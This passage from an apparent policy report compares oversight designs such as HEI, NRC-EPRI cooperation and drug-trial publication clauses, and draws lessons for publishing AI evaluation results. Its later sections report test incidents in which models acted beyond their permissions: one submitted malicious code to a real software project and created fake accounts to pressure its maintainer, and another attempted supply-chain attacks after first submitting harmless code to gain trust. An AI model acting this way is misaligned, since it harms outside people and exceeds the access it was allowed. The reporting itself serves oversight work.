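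If most of the industry money supports the main program, companies now pay more than twice as much toward it as the EPA does. That weakens the assurance that each side's money balances the other's, though it does not show that companies have gained influence over the science. HEI also spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year, which reduced its net assets to $5.9 million.

The EPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 could have made this much worse. President Trump had proposed cutting it by 50 percent, but the law he signed cut it by only 4 percent, according to Healthy Schools Network's *EPA's School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress*. Goodwin (2026) reported that the law funded the agency through September. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists an EPA grant toward HEI's research plan for 2025 to 2030. Neither the EPA nor HEI appears to have announced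 how much HEI received for 2026, and the EPA's overall budget is a poor guide to that amount.

### The nuclear regulator and the industry's researchers

The NRC licenses and inspects US nuclear plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, including the companies that own those plants. The two have cooperated under a memorandum of understanding since 1997, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*. NRC (1997) records that the agency's staff were instructed from the start to consider how joint research would affect the agency's independence and the public's view of it.

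Under their 2021 memorandum, the NRC and EPRI can share costs, exchange data and check together that the data are sound. They may not interpret the results jointly or draw joint conclusions about what the results mean for regulation. EPRI also needs written permission before it can claim that the NRC endorses a study.

Both sides receive the final products of a project and can give them to anyone. But before the final report, neither can publish unreleased results in a journal or at a conference without written approval from senior managers on both sides. Either side could therefore delay an early warning, but it could not stop the other from distributing the finished work.

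The withdrawal rules are better suited to a safety study. Either side can withdraw from a project with 30 days' notice, but the other can continue alone and control whatever it finds afterward. Continuing alone would help an AI evaluator only if it still had the model after the developer withdrew.

The memorandum generally creates no binding obligations, though the parties can make the terms for a particular project binding. Most of the project terms ran until September 30, 2026, and it is unclear whether the parties have renewed them.

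For AI, the most useful part is the ban on joint conclusions. A developer and a government evaluator could agree that a model had completed 30 of 100 tasks, then publish separate assessments of how dangerous that was. The developer might argue that the tasks were easier than a real attack, while the evaluator might reply that a patient attacker could keep trying. Readers would see what the two disagreed about, and neither could present its interpretation as a joint conclusion.

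### A joint method for estimating fire risk

Separating data from conclusions is harder when the two sides also develop the method together, as the NRC and EPRI did for fires at nuclear plants. They published their method in 2005 as *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, usually known by its NRC number, NUREG/CR-6850. It is a guide to probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often each kind of accident could start and how likely it is to get worse.

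Suppose a fire starts in a certain type of electrical cabinet once every 1,000 years of reactor operation. If one in ten of these fires damages important cables, and one in 100 of those leads to reactor core damage, then cabinet fires cause core damage about once in a million years of operation. Analysts who are unsure may choose cautious numbers, but the overestimates multiply. If all three numbers are twice as high as they should be, the final estimate is eight times too high.

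The NRC and EPRI each assembled a team of specialists in fire, electrical circuits, plant systems and human error. EPRI's team leader came from the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, and the NRC's came from Sandia National Laboratories, an FFRDC. Pairs of specialists, one from each side, drafted each part of the method. If a pair disagreed, the two team leaders tried to settle the disagreement. If they couldn't, the project managers at the NRC and EPRI tried. If that failed too, each side could keep its own position and the report would record both.

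The two teams never needed this last step because they agreed on every part of the method after "sometimes-lively discussions". The evidence may have been clear, or neither side may have wanted to delay the project by recording a disagreement. The final report gives the agreed position, so readers cannot easily tell which parts were controversial or how much the result would change under the position that one side gave up.

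All but one of the peer reviewers came from companies that operated nuclear plants, and the other had formerly worked for a group of reactor owners. They knew how plants worked, but they also represented the industry that would have to use the method. The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed it separately. Their *Draft Final NUREG/CR-6850* (2005) recommended publication but called the unfinished trials a "missed opportunity". Two plants had tested parts of the method, but neither had completed a full assessment with it.

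NRC and EPRI's *Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods Enhancements* (2010) confirmed that the original project had tested the parts of the method but not the complete method. Plants later used the complete method when they adopted new, voluntary fire rules, and raised many questions about it. The NRC, EPRI and others in the industry answered 15 of these questions in interim guidance, partly to allow more realistic estimates.

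By then, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry in Washington, had attacked the results. In *Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a letter to the NRC's chairman, its chief nuclear officer, Pietrangelo (2009), argued that the method greatly exaggerated the danger. He wrote that it predicted more than 100 severe fires spreading from low-voltage cabinets, while plants had seen few in 3,000 reactor-years. He warned that exaggerated estimates could divert money from more important safety problems.

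Siu, Coyne and other NRC analysts later examined this criticism in *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*. They compared the plants' risk estimates with past fires that had brought a reactor closer to an accident. When they included the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, past experience suggested a slightly higher risk than the plants had estimated, but without that one fire it suggested a much lower risk.

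Siu and colleagues thought the second comparison was probably closer to the truth, because plants had greatly improved their fire protection since 1975. They concluded that the method might well overstate the risk, but could not confidently estimate by how much. Their analysis partly supported the industry's complaint, which suggests the NRC's staff could still examine the joint method critically.

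The fire project also shows that agreeing on a method can partly decide the conclusion, since how dangerous a fire seems depends on how fast both sides assume it grows. A joint method for AI would involve similar choices, such as how many attempts an attacker gets or what counts as meaningful help with a weapon. The developer and the evaluator could agree on most of these, but they should record any serious disagreement and publish the result under both assumptions. They should also test the whole method before relying on it, because errors can multiply in ways that tests of the separate parts do not reveal.

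### Whom an FFRDC is independent of

The conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs separate the people who assess a product from those who sell it. The long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation limits an FFRDC's outside work and requires it to operate as an autonomous organization or as a separate unit of a parent such as a university. Its agreement with its sponsoring agency lasts up to five years at a time. Before renewing it, the sponsor considers, among other things, how well the center has maintained its objectivity and independence.

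These rules deal well with commercial conflicts of interest. A center that gets its income from an agency and cannot sell its services freely has little to gain from pleasing an AI developer. Its parent organization may have other interests, though, since a university that runs an FFRDC may also receive research money from developers. The sponsor would need to ask about such interests before assigning an assessment.

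The rules do much less to make a center independent of its sponsor, which pays for the work and decides whether to renew the agreement. That is acceptable when the center assesses a company's product, but it is a serious weakness when the sponsor's own judgment is in question.

That weakness affects the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposal that FFRDCs check the National Security Agency's AI standards, because the agency both helps set the threshold for covered models and applies it. The proposal is modeled on the government's approval program for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and officials make the final decision.

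The proposal names four centers that already work on AI and computer security: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure facilities and technical staff, so the government could start faster than if it built a new organization.

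But all four centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. The agency itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be a poor choice to review the agency's decisions. The other three have less direct ties to the agency, but the Defense Department would choose the assessor under the Federation's plan and could be reluctant to embarrass one of its own agencies.

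A review by a center with a different sponsor would be more convincing. An Energy Department laboratory, for example, could check whether the agency had applied the same threshold to every company. The laboratory would need access to the agency's classified tests, and its funding for the review should not depend on the agency or the Defense Department.

The Federation acknowledged that another assessor would add time and cost, but considered the cost manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and facilities. Time may be more limited, because the government has a model for at most 30 days before it is released to trusted partners. Idaho National Laboratory could spend 900 hours on one control system, which would occupy five or six people full time for a month. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark and threshold before a model arrives, leaving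 only the scores to review during the 30 days.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of advanced AI models to take part in an Energy Department testing program. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program, which would test models in classified conditions. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that refused, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

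This would solve the problem of access, which evaluators now get only if developers agree. A developer could not withdraw after a bad result or offer only a version with the safeguards on. However, the bill would not let the department block a model for failing a test, so a developer that took part and supplied the required material could legally release a model that the evaluators considered dangerous.

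The department would give participants a formal report on the risks it found and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with updates at least once a year. Congress would then decide what to do, so the evaluators would not also make the rules. But the same department would design the tests, run them and interpret the results. It would have to arrange independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible", so it could skip them when time or money was short.

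The Energy Department also has its own interest in AI, through its Genesis Mission and its partnership with Anthropic. It might hesitate to criticize a model its laboratories depended on, even without pressure from the developer. One remedy would be to require outside assessment of any model the department uses.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing power. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which could easily take longer than developing the next model.

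The bill has made little progress. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee responsible for the bill, became a cosponsor in March 2026. It also notes that the bill contains no new funding and that opposition from the AI industry might stop it. In June, Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the September 2025 referral to committee as the latest action. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

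### Cost, speed and staff for AI

The table compares the four designs on the practical points that would matter most for AI.

| Design | Cost | Speed | Skilled staff | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Income of about $13 million a year | More than three years for the reanalysis | Outside scientists, chosen by competition | The EPA, which supplies over half the income |
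| NRC and EPRI | Each side pays for its own experts | Years to develop a method | Two full teams | Industry data |
| FFRDC review of the National Security Agency | No public estimate | Might have to fit within 30 days | Existing staff with security clearances | The Defense Department |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No new funding in the bill | Program starts within 90 days; no deadline for each test | Energy Department and its laboratories | The Energy Department |

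An AI version of HEI would be affordable. HEI's annual income is only slightly larger than the $10 million that the government's AI testing center receives. But the AI industry has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers split half the budget equally, each would supply 10 percent of the total, enough that losing one would hurt. They could pay into a common fund several years in advance, so that none could take its money back after a bad finding. Cloud providers, insurers and large business customers could also contribute, since they have their own reasons to want accurate results.

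HEI's method is too slow for testing before release, but it would suit disputes that outlast a single model, such as whether a standard biology test measures real danger. The NRC and EPRI took years to develop their fire method, and using it to fully assess one plant takes an estimated 4,000 to 7,000 hours of engineering work, or about two to three and a half years for one person. AI evaluators could agree on methods with developers before a model is ready and then apply them in weeks. They would have to revise those methods often, and could publish interim changes between full revisions, as the NRC and EPRI did with their 15 interim answers on fire risk.

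A shortage of skilled staff is probably the biggest obstacle to reaching separate conclusions. The NRC's research office had 197 full-time staff and a budget of about $41.5 million in 2021, according to RadWaste Monitor. That budget is roughly four times the AI testing center's annual budget. A smaller agency may have to accept the developer's analysis because it has no experts free to repeat it.

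For the fire project, the NRC relied on Sandia and several outside consultants to match the expertise of EPRI's specialists. The AI testing center could do the same by having a national laboratory analyze the shared test data separately from the developer. The laboratory's scientists would need to be involved from the planning stage, because if they joined after the tests, they could check the calculations but not change what the evaluators measured.

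## How publication rules decide which findings come out

After evaluators analyze their results, someone has to decide whether to make them public. A contract can leave that decision to the evaluators or give some or all of it to the company whose product they tested. In drug research, companies often had a say, and readers of the published papers seldom knew it. In US government testing of AI models, officials appear to have kept more findings from the public than any developer has.

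### Four rights over a draft

The term "pre-publication review" can refer to any of four rights, which give a partner very different amounts of power over a finding.

| Right | What the partner can do | Reasonable use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Read the draft and point out its own trade secrets | Protecting a training method | The partner marks too much as secret |
| Delay | Hold back the report for a time | Fixing a flaw before attackers learn of it | The finding goes out of date |
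| Change | Delete passages or reword conclusions | Correcting a factual error | Readers mistake the partner's view for the evaluators' |
| Stop | Forbid publication | Keeping weapons information secret | Bad results never come out |

Details that are easy to overlook can turn one of these rights into a stronger one. A partner with the right to check a draft can also change it if the evaluators have to delete whatever the partner marks as a trade secret. A right to delay publication is effectively a right to stop it if the delay has no end date. The AI consortium's template avoids this with its 30-day limit, and even the five-year embargo on Idaho's Siemens report had an end date.

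A contract also needs to specify what happens if the partner never replies. If the evaluators need written approval to publish, the partner can block a report by ignoring it, and nobody has to take responsibility for the decision. This can't happen if the evaluators are free to publish once the review period ends.

### What drug trial contracts allowed and what papers disclosed

Drug companies often contract doctors at universities and hospitals to run trials of their products. The protocol, the detailed plan that an ethics committee approves before a trial starts, may record who can publish the results. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) studied protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. The committees opened their files without asking the companies for permission,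 so companies couldn't keep their trials out of the study.

Industry was involved in 647 of the trials, and 456 of their protocols mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of these, or 86 percent, the company could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it before publication. Only 39 protocols left the researchers free of such constraints. The other 24 referred to separate documents that the team couldn't see.

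Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the right to disapprove separately from the right to review, but combined the two because the wording was so ambiguous. The 86 percent therefore covers trials with either right, not only those whose publication a company could have blocked. An earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, by Gøtzsche and colleagues, found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Ambiguous wording can itself do harm, because researchers who can't tell whether a company has a veto may give in to an objection that the company has no right to enforce.

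The team then found published papers for 268 of the trials whose agreements it could read. The protocols for 240 of these trials gave the company a right to review or disapprove. Only 45 of the 240 papers reported this. Another 177 didn't mention an agreement, and 18 suggested that the researchers had been free to publish. Seven other papers suggested the same and had protocols that supported it, so the suggestion was wrong in 18 of the 25 papers that made it.

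The study does not show how often companies used their power, because the team did not ask the researchers whether anyone had interfered. The team found no published paper for 39 percent of the trials with a restrictive agreement, compared with 28 percent of those without one. Only 39 trials had no restrictive agreement, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Companies could also influence the text through employees who were coauthors. Two thirds of the 388 papers that the team found for all the trials had at least one company employee as an author, including 14 of the 37 that suggested unrestricted publication rights. An employee who helps to write a paper can argue for a milder conclusion without invoking any contract. The same could happen if a developer's staff helped to write a government report on its model, so limiting the developer's review rights would achieve little unless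 the evaluators wrote the report themselves.

These protocols are more than 20 years old, and journals now demand more disclosure. Even in 2004, institutions could refuse bad terms. In a survey that year by Mello and colleagues, about 85 percent of 107 US medical schools would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. But a sponsor that wanted these powers could go to one of the other schools. An AI developer could also look for a national laboratory that would grant them, unless the Energy Department set a common rule on publication.

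Kasenda and colleagues accept that a company may sometimes need to delay publication, for example while it applies for a patent, but they do not accept that it may withhold the results completely. They could compare promises with practice only because the ethics committees had kept the protocols. No outside body is known to hold the agreements between governments and AI developers, so nobody can make the same comparison. An inspector general or a congressional committee could keep a copy of each publication clause as signed before the tests begin.

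### Twenty years for a study of diesel exhaust

Companies can also win review rights in court. In 1992 two federal agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, began studying lung cancer among miners who worked near diesel engines. According to *Evaluation of an exposure assessment used in epidemiological studies of diesel exhaust*, critics had complained that earlier studies of railroad workers and truck drivers lacked reliable data on past exposure. The agencies chose eight mines that produced limestone, potash, salt or trona, a mineral used to make soda ash. Diesel exhaust was essentially the only air pollutant in these mines, and in some its level was perhaps ten times what the railroad workers and truck drivers had breathed.

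A coalition of mining companies sued the government in a federal court in Louisiana. The court found that officials had not filed an advisory committee's charter with the right committee of Congress. Because of this error, its later orders gave the coalition and a House committee 90 days to review drafts before the agencies published them. This access did not depend on the drafts containing the companies' trade secrets.

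The dispute was still going on in February 2012, when a lawyer for the coalition wrote to warn several scientific journals against publishing papers from the study. The *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* published the two main papers the next month.

By then the study was 20 years old, and it had counted deaths only up to the end of 1997. The lawsuit and the reviews caused only part of the delay. The scientists also had to work out how much exhaust thousands of miners had breathed over several decades, and they did not publish that work until 2010.

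The study covered 12,315 workers. After adjusting for smoking, the researchers found that the most heavily exposed miners were about three times as likely to die of lung cancer as the least exposed. *Diesel exhaust in miners study*, a 2012 commentary, quotes them calling this the first statistically significant link between the amount of diesel exposure and lung cancer that used quantitative estimates of past exposure and accounted for smoking.

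Critics had serious objections. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of the research, pointed out that lung cancer deaths were 33 percent above the expected number among surface workers but only 21 percent above it among those who had worked underground, even though they had breathed eight times as much exhaust on average. The result about heavy exposure came from a more detailed comparison of about 200 miners who had died of lung cancer with similar miners who had not. Unlike the overall death rates, that comparison could adjust for smoking.

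In June 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified diesel exhaust as "carcinogenic to humans". *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study* (Crump, Van Landingham and colleagues, 2015) says the miners study influenced that decision. The agency relies on published evidence, so if the papers had come out a few months later, it would probably have had to decide without them.

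Crump and colleagues analyzed the same data with additional estimates of exposure. Their results were similar to the original ones at first, but adjusting for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, made the evidence against diesel exhaust much weaker. Later in 2015 a Health Effects Institute panel reviewed the miners study. Its chairman, Daniel Krewski, had led the institute's reanalysis of the air pollution studies. The panel concluded that the study was well designed and could be used to estimate how much the risk rises with exposure, although it noted some uncertainties.

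This later criticism was more useful than the companies' private review of the drafts because both sides could read the study, test the objection about radon and see how much difference it made. An AI developer that disagrees with a finding can also criticize it after publication, and doesn't need a right to delay the report.

### The halt to US model reviews

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI (the US testing center's name at the time) to pause its public reports on AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, and the center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

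The halt appeared to still be in force five months later, when ABC News carried the Associated Press story. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced an end to it. The White House had finalized its testing framework in August, so work on the framework can't explain the continued silence, though officials may consider other parts of the order unfinished.

A complete halt has an advantage over a case-by-case veto because it hides good and bad results alike, so the few reports already published don't become a misleading sample. That advantage would disappear if officials began to release selected reports, or if developers described their own results while the center had to stay silent. The center's partners can already publish more than it can. Scale, for example, published its DualChem scores in October, as FedScoop reported.

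The government treats other dangerous products differently. As the Associated Press pointed out, it crash-tests cars with dummies inside and shares the data with the public. Car makers also have trade secrets, but a crash test can show how badly a dummy was damaged without revealing how the company designed the car. A comparable AI report would describe what the model did in the test but not how the developer built the model.

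The order to stop seems to have come from inside the government, not from the developers' contracts. A clear contractual right to publish would therefore not have been enough. The center would also need protection from its superiors, such as a law requiring it to release a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date.

### The UK institute and Anthropic publish on the same day

The UK AI Security Institute has continued to publish even when the news was bad for a developer and for itself. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test, according to its *Incident Report*. AI models had taken sustained action against real people and organizations outside the test. The institute disclosed this a week later, on August 4.

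The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the institute had asked to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. The model took unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

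UK AISI admitted that its own choices had "to some degree" made the incident possible, The Record reported. The institute then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why the model had behaved as it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic's assessment came out on the same day, October 23. The two organizations had agreed to publish together or at least knew each other's plans, so Anthropic was not replying to a report it had first seen in public.

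The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The model also attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behavior, though less prominently.

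Anthropic described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organizations disagreed about why newer Claude models had behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested as possible reasons. If training explains the improvement, it should carry over to ordinary use, but a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere. Separate reports let readers see this disagreement, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ban on joint conclusions has a similar effect.

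The episode is weaker evidence of the institute's freedom to publish than it first appears. The model had affected real people, so the institute could hardly have kept quiet, whatever its agreement with Anthropic allowed. A September report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), is better evidence because no outside incident during the test forced its release. The institute tested an OpenAI model in a simulation where other AI models played the outside world.

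GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on outside software projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It sometimes submitted harmless code first, presumably to gain the developers' trust. It still attempted attacks, though less often, when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. Souly and colleagues warned that the model might have acted partly because it recognized the simulation, but they still considered the behavior worrying.

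Both findings concern what models do without permission during hacking tests. On October 26, the institute also published two studies of biological risks on UK AISI's blog. These dealt with open models for protein research and with whether coding agents could rebuild biological tools, so their publication does not show that the institute could publish a finding that a named company's model helps people make a pathogen.

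### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has disclosed more about its publication terms than either government center. It reviewed Anthropic in October and November 2026 under different terms, and the review with terms that looked stricter led to the more open report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic had the right to stop the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

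METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR did not describe the examples, but readers at least learned that they were less reassuring than the published evidence.

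A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because evaluators may leave out criticism they expect the company to block. The harsh wording suggests that METR did not hold back much, though nobody outside can tell whether it held back at all.

In mid-October, Anthropic gave six people from METR almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article from a Japanese news site. The article also says that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from the November reports, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

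METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

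The wider access probably explains this. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report, while in November the evaluators had seen a great deal of other private data. An evaluator with more access may reach a better conclusion but be able to show readers a smaller share of the reasons for it. That is a drawback, but giving up the access to publish a complete report on weaker evidence would be a mistake.

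*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the company's best guess but sounded more certain than the company was.

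METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report could not have known how close the decision was.

METR has also developed some simple ways to show a company's influence on a report. The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) published both its original text and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. The original text found that an earlier Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion. Readers could judge whether the changes to the review were corrections or concessions.

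METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot study of four developers, states in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions. A government evaluator could include a similar sentence in every report with almost no effort, but only if its contract lets it disclose that a partner removed something.

An outside evaluator can also judge what was deleted from a public report. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the deletions justified on balance. Readers who see only the public version can't check that judgment.

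### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Publication rules cover a company's employees as well as its evaluators, who often rely on information from those employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

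OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

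Without the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers ignored a clear rule or OpenAI applied a vague one harshly. A company has good reason to punish an employee who passes on secrets without permission, even to an evaluator it trusts. But an employee whose job includes talking to that evaluator needs to know where the limits are.

Either way, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators. This could weaken an assessment even if nobody edits the report, because the evaluators would never hear about the problem. The effect is hard to detect, since nobody can count the warnings employees withheld.

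A contract can reduce this risk. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR after a configuration mistake let some of its models reach the open internet during tests. The agreement allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. A government agreement could also bar the developer from punishing employees for answering an evaluator's questions, and name a secure channel for sensitive material so that both sides know what is allowed.

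### How much a delay costs

A delay that is harmless in drug research can make an AI finding almost useless. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

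The number of doublings during a delay is its length in months divided by 3.6. A 30-day review (about one month) gives 0.3 doublings, and a five-year embargo (60 months) gives about 17. Over the delay, task length grows by a factor of two raised to the number of doublings.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (AI consortium template) | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
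| 90 days (miners study) | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 5 years (CRADA embargo) | 17 | About 100,000 times | 2.8 million hours |

The last figure is about 1,400 years of full-time work and shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the pace could change long before five years have passed and few tasks that long exist for testing. If the doubling time were twice as long, growth over five years would still be more than 300-fold. At almost any plausible pace, a report released after five years would describe a model of mainly historical interest.

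Time horizons measure skill at software tasks, not danger. A model can get much better at programming without improving as much at chemistry, and its safeguards may improve over the same period. The calculation is most relevant to cyber risks, where the skills overlap with programming.

Publication delays also affect reassuring findings more than warnings. If evaluators show that a model can carry out a certain attack, the developer's later models probably can too, unless the developer removes the ability, so the warning stays relevant. A finding that a model can't carry out the attack may be out of date within months, and someone who reads it after a long embargo could be reassured about a danger that has since appeared.

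The UK institute took 87 days after detecting its incident to publish a full investigation, almost as long as the miners' review period, but it disclosed the basic facts within a week. A long investigation is much less of a problem when a short warning comes first, so a contract could set separate deadlines for the warning and the full report.

### Separating hazardous detail from the finding

Evaluators should withhold the parts of a report that can directly help an attacker, including working attack code, the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the steps for making a dangerous substance, and facts about nuclear weapon design. They should withhold some of these permanently and others only until the developer has fixed the flaw.

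The verdict, method and limits of a test usually carry different risks when published. Suppose evaluators spent three weeks testing a model with its safeguards off, and it completed a realistic network attack in 12 of 60 attempts. They could publish all of that, name the version they tested and add that they had not examined attacks on industrial equipment. This would show readers how serious the problem was and how hard the evaluators had looked, but give attackers very little help.

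Souly and colleagues' study of GPT-6 Astra shows that evaluators can publish findings without releasing reusable attack code. Their public summary identifies the model, compares it with its predecessors, explains the simulation and discusses its main weakness. It describes the attacks only in general terms, such as fake identities and malicious contributions.

A model's score on a test of nuclear knowledge can itself reveal a secret, so evaluators may have to report only a broad conclusion. Even publishing a verdict can be dangerous for a short time, because attackers who learn that a popular model has a serious unrepaired flaw will know where to look. These risks justify a broader summary or a brief delay, but they don't justify withholding the verdict from the public entirely.

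The November METR assessment presents a harder problem because the evidence for its verdict was largely the same material as the sensitive detail. The most informative evidence was about how quickly Anthropic could do research, and the company feared that competitors could use it to speed up their own work. That could increase the danger from AI in general, even though the evidence wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

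*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the public needs the evidence as well as the verdict. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so a verdict about this depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment. If other researchers can't examine the evidence, they can't find mistakes in that judgment or develop better standards. The argument is strongest for new and disputed questions like this one, and weaker for a simple test with a clear outcome, such as whether a model broke into a particular network, where readers can learn most of what they need from the number of attempts and successes.

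When evaluators must withhold evidence, they can describe its type, explain why they left it out and say whether it made them more or less worried, as METR has done in its reviews of Anthropic. A second team could then check the full version, as happened in the reanalysis of the air pollution studies.
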